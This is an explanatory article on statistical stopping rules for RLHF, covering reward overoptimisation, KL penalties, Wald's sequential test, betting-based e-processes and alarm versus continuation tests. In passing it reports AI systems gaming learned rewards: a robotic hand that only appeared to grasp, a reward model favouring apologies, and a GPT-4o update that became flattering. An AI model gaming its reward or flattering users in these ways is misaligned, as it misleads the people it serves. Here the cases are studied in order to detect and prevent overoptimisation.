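# Sequential Tests for Deciding When to Stop Reinforcement Learning Against a Learned Reward

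## What does it mean to stop training against a learned reward, and why stop?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, such as summarising an article. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then trains to raise the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people want. Training against this score usually improves the answers for a while, but past some point it often makes them worse, even though the score keeps rising.

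Developers therefore have to decide when to stop. Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for decisions like this, where evidence arrives in stages and someone must choose after each stage whether to continue. Doctors use it to end clinical trials early. For RLHF, it could provide a stopping rule with a known probability of error, so that developers don't have to judge a noisy graph by eye.

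### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that turns prompts into answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out a loop that later work has largely kept. Their labellers read a Reddit post with two summaries and chose the better summary. The reward model learned from those choices. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its training minimises

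−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means odds of about 88% for the higher-scoring answer.

The reinforcement learning begins only after that. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats for thousands of steps. Every so often, the developers save a checkpoint, a frozen copy of the policy that they can test or go back to.

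The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. It can come from a language-model judge with a written rubric. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the "verifiable" rewards of mathematics and programming are proxies, because unit tests are incomplete and a check on the final answer usually ignores the steps before it. The true reward is the quality that the proxy stands in for. Nobody observes it directly, and the nearest thing is a gold label, a costly judgement that developers agree to treat as a measurement of true reward. One example is a human comparison in which the rater does not know which model wrote which answer.

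To track how far the policy has moved, developers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

KL = average of [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting model, and the average runs over answers that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping the models changes its value, but it costs only one extra pass through the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the log ratio from the reward. This KL penalty has two purposes: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

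Stopping means deciding when to end training and which checkpoint to keep. A team that stops late can still go back to an earlier checkpoint if it can tell which one was best.

### Overoptimisation is not overfitting

Overoptimisation is training past the point where true reward peaks while proxy reward still rises. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so its score improves on those examples but worsens on held-out ones. An overoptimised model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but proxy reward no longer tracks true reward. Testing on held-out prompts therefore exposes overfitting, but it exposes overoptimisation only if the measure also changes.

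Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies under a range of KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Labellers found that light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Each policy was trained separately with its own penalty, so these results show the pattern across policies, not within a single run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern within one rubric-judged run of a newer model, where gold reward peaked near step 240 and then declined while the proxy reward kept rising.

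Random error in the reward model shrinks the gain in true reward but is not enough to make true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. True reward declines only when the reward model's errors favour the answers that training makes more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Policy drift makes such errors worse, because the reward model was trained on answers from an earlier policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) argues that the current policy can move into regions where that model is less reliable.

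Not every flawed proxy leads to a decline in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it does no harm because it still ranks all answers correctly. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that some errors speed up the rise in true reward by steering training away from mediocre answers. A rule that ended every run at a fixed step would therefore cut short some runs that were still improving.

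### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the standard curves for overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded the scores from both the proxies and the larger model.

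They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which changes no parameters: the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means harder optimisation. For best-of-n they computed KL as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows. They wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of KL. The reason for the root is that KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so d grows in proportion to the change itself. With R(d) as the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the fitted curves were

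R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n.

Here α sets how much each unit of distance brings at first and β how fast that benefit wears away; each method has its own values. The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which vanishes when log d = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1),

and the gain there is βd*. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

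d* = α/(2β),

with a gain of α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score. It is the peak's location.)

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less well supported. It has infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start of a run, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It worked well, but a plain quadratic in d worked about equally well.

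It is hard to compute d* in advance, because α and β come from fitting gold scores along the curve, and a real run has only a few noisy human labels instead of a gold reward model. The coefficients also change with the reward model's size and training data, so values from an earlier project may not apply. Small errors matter a great deal because d* depends exponentially on α/β. Overestimating a ratio of 3 by 10% moves the estimated peak from a KL of about 55 to about 99.

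Later theory has partly closed this gap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the attainable gain grows no faster than the square root of min(log M, K), up to constants, where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. The budget should then grow like log(pM), where p measures how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on M. But the experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers instead of policy training, and nobody knows p for a real dataset. The result also gives only a scaling rule for the budget, not the step at which to stop.

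KL can also be a misleading measure of how far training has progressed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out items fell from 0.50 to 0.33 within 30 training steps, before KL had reached 0.01.

### A KL penalty compared with an early stop

A KL penalty may not remove the need to decide when to stop, though many developers hope it will. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that gold reward depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, so they likened its effect to early stopping. They warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. By contrast, Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, but gives no measurements to support this.

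If Gao and colleagues are right, the penalty does not remove the problem. Its weight determines where the policy settles, so the developer needs to know as much about the peak to choose a good weight as to choose a stopping step, and must choose the weight before the run has produced any evidence. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. With a single reward model, the penalty prevented overoptimisation only at a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. With several reward models combined conservatively, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. This is a good argument for better rewards, and perhaps some runs with such rewards need no stopping rule, but the experiment covered only runs of 3,000 PPO steps, with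 a 7-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward.

Some developers now use no penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large runs that succeeded without one, and adds that a penalty only confines the search to a smaller region without fixing the faulty reward. Without a penalty, nothing keeps the policy near its starting point, so the decision to stop matters more.

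### Signals available during a run

The training loss takes no extra work to compute, but it is almost useless for deciding when to stop. OpenAI's tutorial code, *Tensorflow Policy Gradient Implementation Examples*, comes with a warning that the "loss" in policy-gradient training is not a loss function in the usual supervised sense. It is an average over answers the current policy has just generated, weighted by their learned reward, so its values at two different steps are computed from different data. The calculation also doesn't include the true reward.

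Proxy reward also requires no extra measurement, but it rises during overoptimisation by definition, so a rise is a poor guide to when to stop. Its level is a poor guide too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two runs that had reached similar proxy reward by step 1,200 but differed clearly in gold reward.

Scoring the policy with a held-out reward model takes more data and computation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised the policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the held-out model giving the lower scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the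 two models may share the same mistakes. So although divergence is evidence that something is wrong, the models may agree only because they have the same errors, which is why deciding when to stop without gold labels is a separate problem.

Gold labels are the most direct evidence on the question, and the most expensive. Bai and colleagues describe crowdworker comparisons of saved checkpoints as the rigorous way to study the problem, but a slow and expensive one. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of labeller hours for their training set, yet their labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. More labels can average out the noise from this disagreement, but not an error that the labellers share. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping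 a ball.

An error of the same type reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that made the model markedly more flattering. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. A stopping rule based on those users' preferences would have missed the problem even if its statistics were sound.

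### False stops and late stops

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a default claim that we reject only on strong evidence. Here the null hypothesis is that the run's true reward is not falling, and rejecting it means stopping the run. Two mistakes are possible. A false stop ends a run whose true reward is not falling, so the developer loses any improvement still to come. A late stop lets a run continue after its true reward has begun to fall, so the developer spends compute on harmful training steps and may release a worse model.

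The test's error rate is the probability of rejecting a true null, which here means a false stop. The designer sets it in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null, and it must be stated for a particular size of drop. For example, a test may have 90% power to detect a drop of ten points but hardly any to detect a drop of one. One minus the power is the probability that training continues despite the drop. For a fixed number of labels, reducing the rate of false stops makes late stops more common. If the test instead requires evidence of benefit before training can continue, the two errors switch roles.

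### A run with twenty checkpoints

In a hypothetical run that saves 20 checkpoints, raters compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's on 200 fresh prompts. They make one comparison per prompt, with no ties, and don't know which model wrote which answer. The true win rate is the probability that a rater prefers the checkpoint's answer. It starts at 0.50, because the starting model is compared with itself, and rises by 0.012 per checkpoint to 0.62 at checkpoint 10. It then declines to 0.62 − 0.001 × j² at j checkpoints after the peak.

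The numbers are invented, but the shape is plausible. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the step count, so d, the square root of KL, grows by about the same amount between checkpoints. If win rate moves in proportion to gold reward, their reinforcement-learning curve with this peak would at first fall by about 0.0006 × j², and their best-of-n curve by about 0.0012 × j². Both curves are nearly flat at the peak, so the first losses are tiny.

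The observed win rate at a checkpoint has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/200), where p is the true win rate. This is about 0.035 at every checkpoint in this run. The difference between two checkpoints' observed win rates has a standard error of about 0.049. The last column of the table gives the power of a single one-sided test, with a 5% error rate, comparing each checkpoint with checkpoint 10.

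| Checkpoint | True win rate | Fall from peak | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | – | – |
| 11 | 0.619 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 13 | 0.611 | 0.009 | 7% |
| 15 | 0.595 | 0.025 | 13% |
| 17 | 0.571 | 0.049 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.520 | 0.100 | 65% |

Three checkpoints after the peak, the win rate has fallen by about a quarter of the standard error of one evaluation. If the raters repeated the whole exercise many times, checkpoint 13 would score higher than checkpoint 10 in about 43% of the repetitions. Even at checkpoint 20, where the model has lost five sixths of its gain, the test misses the fall about one time in three. Detecting the fall would be harder in practice than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the developer looks only once and already knows where the peak was. The win rate also never drops below 0.50, so in this run there would be no harm relative to the starting model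 for a test to detect.

Stopping at the first observed drop does not solve the problem, because the observed win rate falls from one checkpoint to the next about 40% of the time even while every checkpoint is truly better than the one before. More labels would help, but most teams could not afford enough of them. To detect the fall at checkpoint 13 with 80% power, raters would need to make about 36,000 comparisons at each of the two checkpoints, compared with 4,000 for the entire run.

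## Why can an ordinary test not be repeated at every checkpoint, and what can?

A test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate only if the developer runs it once. Suppose the true win rate against the starting model stays at 0.50 through all 20 checkpoints of a run. At each checkpoint, raters make fresh comparisons and the developer tests whether the win rate has fallen below 0.50. Each test has a 5% chance of causing a false stop, so the chance of at least one false stop in 20 tests is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A false stop becomes more likely than not by the 14th checkpoint.

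The simplest fix is to divide the 5% equally among the 20 tests, giving each an error rate of 0.25%. The total error rate then cannot exceed 5%, however the tests depend on one another. But the developer has to choose the number of tests in advance, and the tests lose much of their power. In the hypothetical run with a peak at checkpoint 10, the test comparing checkpoint 20 with the peak had 65% power at the 5% level, but has only about 22% at the 0.25% level.

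### Looking again at accumulating data

The overall error rate grows more slowly than with fresh data when raters keep adding comparisons to a single frozen checkpoint and the developer retests all of them each time, because successive tests share most of their data and tend to produce the same errors. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this growth in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969). Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reprints their figures for a 5% test repeated after every observation. The table compares them with the figures for fresh data.

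| Number of tests | Fresh data each time | Accumulating, normal outcomes | Accumulating, win-or-lose outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 92% | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The last column starts low because a two-sided test needs at least six results in the same direction to be significant, so a handful of wins and losses rarely is. A developer who retests after every 200 comparisons would get rates closer to those in the column for normal outcomes. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives 1.07% as the threshold at each of ten looks that brings the overall rate back to 5%. The stopping rules of clinical trials refine this correction, but they also need some plan for the looks.

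Without a correction, someone who retests for long enough is typically certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, as Ramdas and Wang (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. The observed difference, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data arrive and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s, and Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Researchers continued to do it anyway. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. It is reasonable to want to avoid collecting data one may not need, but the ordinary test is the wrong tool for deciding when to stop.

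### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald devised a test for this situation during the Second World War. According to Ludbrook, he could publish it only after the war because it was a classified technique for testing munitions.

Wald's test compares two exact hypotheses. Here the null is that raters prefer the checkpoint's answer with probability 0.5, and the alternative is that this probability is 0.6. Rejecting this null is good news, unlike in a test for harm. After each comparison the developer updates the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of all the results so far under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. A win multiplies L by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The developer sets an upper boundary A and a lower boundary B, and continues the comparisons until L reaches one of them. The developer rejects the null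 at A and accepts it at B.

The boundaries determine the error rates by a short argument. Any sequence of results that ends with L at or above A is at least A times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Let α be the probability of a false rejection and β the probability of a missed one. Adding up all the sequences that end in rejection gives

1 − β ≥ Aα,

and the same reasoning at the lower boundary gives

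β ≤ B(1 − α).

If L always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities, so Wald proposed A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). With both error rates at 5%, these are 19 and 1/19. In practice L moves in jumps and usually overshoots, so Wald's approximate boundaries do not guarantee the intended error rates, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) warn in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. The possible excess is tiny here, since the first inequality limits α to 1/19, or 5.3%. A cautious developer can use 20 and 1/20 instead, which keep both rates at or below 5%. Fischer and Ramdas's less wasteful remedy is to modify the likelihood ratio so that it does not overshoot. This keeps the guarantee and took fewer samples than Wald's approximate test in their simulations.

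The expected number of comparisons follows from the logarithm of L (natural logarithms throughout). A win adds 0.182 to it and a loss subtracts 0.223. If the true rate is 0.6, the average change per comparison is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020.

Wald showed that the average final value of log L equals this average change times the average number of comparisons. With boundaries at 20 and 1/20, log L ends near +3.0 about 95% of the time and near −3.0 about 5% of the time, so its average final value is about 2.7. Dividing by the average change of 0.020 gives about 134 comparisons. Ramdas and Wang simulated this case 10,000 times and found an average of 139 comparisons when the true rate was 0.6 and 138 when it was 0.5. A test with a fixed sample size needs 280 comparisons for the same error rates.

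Wald proved that no other test with error rates as low can have a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis. The sequential test saves the most samples when early results clearly favor one hypothesis, and it saves fewer when the truth lies between the two. At a true rate of 0.55, Ramdas and Wang's simulated tests took 235 comparisons on average and rejected the null only about half the time. A single test can also take more than 280 comparisons.

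Wald's error rates hold only if the developer keeps sampling until the test reaches a boundary and then stops, which is a drawback for training. Real evaluations end because the labelling budget runs out or a deadline arrives, and sometimes a colleague asks for another hundred comparisons after the test has already accepted the null.

### Testing by betting

A guarantee that survives all of this comes from thinking of evidence as money won in a game. Ramdas and colleagues trace the idea to Jean Ville's work of 1939. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the win rate is at most μ₀. Let x be 1 if the rater prefers the checkpoint's answer and 0 otherwise. Each comparison multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

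1 + λ(x − μ₀),

where λ is the size of the bet. It must lie between 0 and 1/μ₀, so that wealth never becomes negative, and the sceptic must choose it before seeing x. With μ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, a win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so the wealth is Wald's likelihood ratio under another name. In general, as Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, show, the bet that matches an alternative win rate p₁ is λ = (p₁ − μ₀) / (μ₀(1 − μ₀)).

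If the null is true, the sceptic cannot expect to make money. Let W be the wealth before a comparison. By then the sceptic has already chosen λ, so the expected wealth afterwards, given everything that has happened so far, is

W × [1 + λ(E(x | past) − μ₀)].

Under the null, E(x | past) is at most μ₀. Since λ is not negative, the square bracket is at most 1 and the expected wealth is at most W. This holds at every comparison, so expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. The sceptic must bet before seeing x, because a sceptic who saw x first would bet only on wins and grow wealthier under any hypothesis.

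Choosing when to stop does not help the sceptic either, because stopping is the same as setting λ to 0 from then on, which the rules already allow. The sceptic's expected wealth is therefore at most 1 at any stopping time, even one that depends on the results. A non-negative process with this property is called an e-process, and large values are evidence against the null.

The proof does not assume that comparisons are independent, but it does need the chance of a win, given the past, to be at most μ₀ each time. An overall rate of at most μ₀ is not enough. In a counterexample from Bhardwaj and colleagues, a single fair coin toss decides every result. Each result is a win with probability one half, but whenever the coin lands heads, a sceptic betting λ = 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.5 eight times in a row and ends above 25, so the test would falsely reject half the time. A milder version of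 this problem could happen if a rater saw many near-copies of the same prompt and gave them all the same verdict. Drawing prompts independently at random avoids it.

### From wealth to a stopping rule

Ville's inequality turns expected wealth into an error rate. For any threshold c above 1, if the null is true,

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To prove this, suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as wealth reaches c, or after N comparisons if it has not. The expected final wealth is at most 1. It is also at least c times the probability of having reached c, because the wealth is at least c in those cases and never negative in the others. So the probability of reaching c within N comparisons is at most 1/c. This holds for every N, so the probability of ever reaching c is also at most 1/c.

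The test therefore rejects the null when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. The developer may look after every comparison, stop early for any reason, or continue long past the planned end, and the probability of ever rejecting a true null remains at most 5%.

The actual probability is usually lower. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly. When the true win rate is exactly 0.5, expected wealth stays at 1, so the contributions from all sequences must sum to 1. After 150 comparisons with λ = 0.4, sequences that have reached the threshold of 20 contribute 0.64, of which 0.59 is wealth up to the threshold and 0.05 is overshoot beyond it. Sequences that have not reached the threshold contribute the remaining 0.36. Dividing 0.59 by 20 gives the true rate of false rejections by that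 point, 2.95%.

### One hundred and fifty comparisons

Suppose a checkpoint's true win rate is 0.6, roughly the rate at checkpoint 8 of the hypothetical run, and the developer tests the null that the rate is at most 0.5. With λ = 0.4, log wealth grows by an average of 0.0201 per comparison, the same as in Wald's test. The logarithm of the threshold, 20, is 3.00, so the sceptic needs about 3.00 / 0.0201, or roughly 150, comparisons on average. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove that this division gives the correct leading term for the average stopping time, with an error that grows only like the square root of the log threshold.

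The time varies widely around the average, and luck in the first few dozen comparisons can double or halve it. The following table shows what each rule achieves by comparison 150, combining the calculations of de la Peña and colleagues with the corresponding figures for a fixed-sample test.

| Rule | False rejections by 150 | Power by 150 | When the developer may look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | about 4% | about 77% | once, at 150 |
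| Reject when wealth reaches 13.15 | 4.99% | 71% | any time up to 150 |
| Reject when wealth reaches 20 | 2.95% | 64% | any time, without limit |

Being able to stop at any time, with no maximum number of comparisons, lowers the power at 150 comparisons from 77% to 64%. A developer who can commit to a maximum of 150 recovers about half of the loss. However, a betting test that has not yet rejected can continue, whereas an ordinary test that narrowly fails at 150 cannot be extended. For 95% power, the ordinary test always needs 280 comparisons. The betting test needs about 390 for the same power, by a normal approximation, but it usually finishes much sooner and averages about 150, so the loss of power looks worthwhile on most labelling budgets.

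The betting test looks worse when the checkpoint is no better than the starting model. Without a lower boundary, the test has no natural end in that case, so the developer has to give up at some point. Giving up does not raise the chance of a false rejection, but a failure to reject is only weak evidence that the checkpoint is no better unless the developer has also calculated the test's power.

The size of the bet, λ, affects how quickly the test detects a real improvement. A poor choice can prevent the test from ever detecting one, but it cannot raise the rate of false rejections above 5%.

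| True win rate | Comparisons needed with λ = 0.2 | Comparisons needed with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks |
| 0.55 | about 600 | wealth does not grow |
| 0.60 | about 200 | about 150 |
| 0.62 | about 160 | about 105 |

With λ = 0.4, wealth grows in the long run only if the true rate is above 0.55. A larger bet gains more from each win, but a loss outweighs a win, because one of each multiplies wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. This is why Ramdas and colleagues recommend choosing the bet that maximises expected log wealth instead of expected wealth. At a true rate of 0.6, expected wealth is greatest with the maximum bet of λ = 2, which doubles wealth after each win but reduces it to zero at the first loss, after which no further evidence can increase it.

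Developers rarely know the true rate in advance, so they need to hedge their choice of λ. The sceptic can adjust λ as results come in, provided that each bet depends only on earlier comparisons, or split the starting money between several values of λ and add up the winnings. The total from splitting is still an e-process, because expected values add. Splitting the money equally between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4 leaves the sceptic with at least half of what the better value alone would have produced. At a true rate of 0.6, making up a factor of two takes about 34 extra comparisons.

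### Confidence sequences

A test gives a yes or no about one value of the win rate, but developers often want a range. They can get one by running the betting test against every candidate value at once. For each candidate m, a separate sceptic bets against the hypothesis that the win rate is exactly m, covering both higher and lower values. At any moment, the interval consists of the candidates whose sceptics have never reached a wealth of 20.

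These intervals form a confidence sequence. An interval excludes the true win rate only if the wealth of the sceptic betting against that rate reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%. So with probability at least 95%, every interval in the sequence contains the true win rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only for one sample size, fixed in advance.

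The drawback of a confidence sequence is that its intervals are wider than ordinary ones. Suppose the checkpoint has won 120 of 200 comparisons. The ordinary interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.67. If each sceptic spreads the starting money evenly over all possible win rates, the confidence sequence gives an interval from about 0.48 to 0.71, which is two thirds wider and still contains 0.5. Yet the same results would have raised the wealth of the sceptic with λ = 0.4 to 56, well past the threshold for rejection. That sceptic bet everything on a rate near 0.6 and happened to be right, while the others also bet on rates that turned out to be irrelevant. A developer with one clear question is therefore better off testing it directly and using the confidence sequence to describe the answer.

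*CELEUS* (2026) applies confidence sequences to language-model benchmarks. It evaluates a fixed model on questions from a fixed pool and stops when the interval is narrow enough. It reached the target precision after evaluating 54–62% fewer questions than the methods it was compared with. The saving comes from picking informative questions and using predicted scores for the rest, not from betting, which keeps the intervals valid throughout this process. The same combination could reduce the number of gold labels needed at a single checkpoint.

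### What a crossing says later on

If wealth reaches 20 and then collapses, the rejection still stands, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 20. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software on an extreme case. After wealth crossed the threshold at the 14th trial, they fed in 340 failures in a row, and the software correctly kept the rejection. They note that programs often get this wrong by recomputing the verdict from current wealth. Ville's inequality also makes 1 divided by the highest wealth so far a valid p-value at any time, so a sceptic whose wealth peaked at 50 can report 0.02 even if that wealth was later lost.

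The crossing rejects the claim that the chance of a win was at most 0.5 at every comparison up to that point. It does not make the checkpoint 95% likely to be better than the starting model, because that probability also depends on how often checkpoints are better. A frozen checkpoint's win rate does not change if the raters and the source of prompts stay the same, so past comparisons are also evidence about its present win rate. A long collapse after a crossing would then suggest either that the crossing was a false alarm, which has at most a 5% chance of happening when the rejected claim is true, or that something in the evaluation had changed. A sensible developer would investigate, even though the formal rejection stands.

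Because training produces a new policy at each checkpoint, repeating the betting test can accumulate false rejections just as repeating the ordinary test does. This happens if the developer resets the wealth to 1 at every checkpoint and rejects whenever it reaches 20. If none of 20 checkpoints is better than the starting model and each is tested with 150 comparisons, a 2.95% chance of a false rejection at each checkpoint gives a 45% chance of at least one. Raising the threshold to 400 would reduce that overall chance to below 5%, but a checkpoint with a true rate of 0.6 would then need about 300 comparisons instead of 150.

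The developer can instead carry the wealth over from one checkpoint to the next. The 5% guarantee then covers the whole run, for the single null hypothesis that no checkpoint so far has been better than the starting model. In the hypothetical run, with 200 comparisons per checkpoint and λ = 0.4, average log wealth falls to −6.6 at checkpoint 4 because the early gains are too small for such a large bet. It passes the threshold of 3.0 during checkpoint 9, one checkpoint before the true win rate peaks at 0.62. It then keeps rising until checkpoint 18, when the win rate has fallen to 0.556, because average log wealth rises whenever the win rate is above 0.55, even if the win rate is falling.

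## Should the test look for harm before stopping, or for benefit before continuing?

The choice of null hypothesis determines whether a test limits false stops or the approval of bad checkpoints. Let D be a checkpoint's true win rate minus a reference model's, and let ε ≥ 0 be the largest drop in win rate the developer will accept.

In an alarm test, the null hypothesis is that the run is healthy (D ≥ −ε). Training continues until the labels provide enough evidence to reject this hypothesis, so the error rate α is the probability of a false stop. In a continuation test, the null hypothesis is that the checkpoint is not good enough (D ≤ −ε). The developer continues training or accepts the checkpoint only if the labels provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, so α is the probability of a false approval.

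With plenty of labels the two tests nearly always agree, but with few labels they tend to give opposite answers. Let D̂ be the observed difference and s its standard error. At a 5% error rate, training continues under the alarm test if

D̂ + 1.645s ≥ −ε,

and under the continuation test if

D̂ − 1.645s ≥ −ε.

Noisier data increase the standard error s, which makes the alarm test easier to pass and the continuation test harder. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give the example of an updated model that has lost 0.20 when the tolerance is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.10. A developer who releases the update unless a test detects harm will release it with probability 0.56, while one who requires evidence that the loss is tolerable will release it with probability 0.0008.

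### The same labels under both tests

For the hypothetical run with 20 checkpoints, the table shows how often training would continue after a single test against checkpoint 10, the true peak. The alarm test has no tolerance, and the continuation test allows a loss of 0.02.

| Checkpoint | Fall from peak | Continues under alarm test | Continues under continuation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.001 | 95% | 10% |
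| 13 | 0.009 | 93% | 8% |
| 15 | 0.025 | 87% | 4% |
| 17 | 0.049 | 74% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.100 | 35% | under 0.1% |

Checkpoint 11 is practically as good as the peak, yet the continuation test would end the run there nine times out of ten. At checkpoint 20, the alarm test can let training continue when it should stop, and this happens more often with fewer labels. With only 50 comparisons per checkpoint instead of 200, training would continue there about 74% of the time. The alarm test therefore creates a bad incentive, because a developer can get longer runs by buying fewer labels, whereas buying fewer labels under a continuation test leads to fewer approvals.

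A continuation test is a poor rule for deciding whether to keep training. At checkpoint 1 the true win rate is 0.512, and a test that requires evidence of a rate above 0.50 would pass it only about 10% of the time, so most runs would end before the policy had improved much. It makes more sense to let training proceed under an alarm test and apply the continuation test to the checkpoints that someone wants to keep or release. Checkpoints are easy to save, so they can be approved later, once there are more labels.

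The gap between the tests widens when the developer checks several groups of tasks or users separately. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that had lost slightly more than the tolerance on one group, with 512 examples per group. Their alarm rule divided the 5% error rate among the groups to avoid false alarms. It released the harmful model in 92.7% of trials with one group, and this rose to 99.7% with 32 groups because dividing the error rate makes each alarm harder to trigger. A continuation test that required every group to pass at the 5% level released the model in only 2.6% of trials with 32 groups. This test doesn't need to divide the error rate, because a harmful model must pass the test on at least one group where its loss exceeds the tolerance.

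### Which model to compare with

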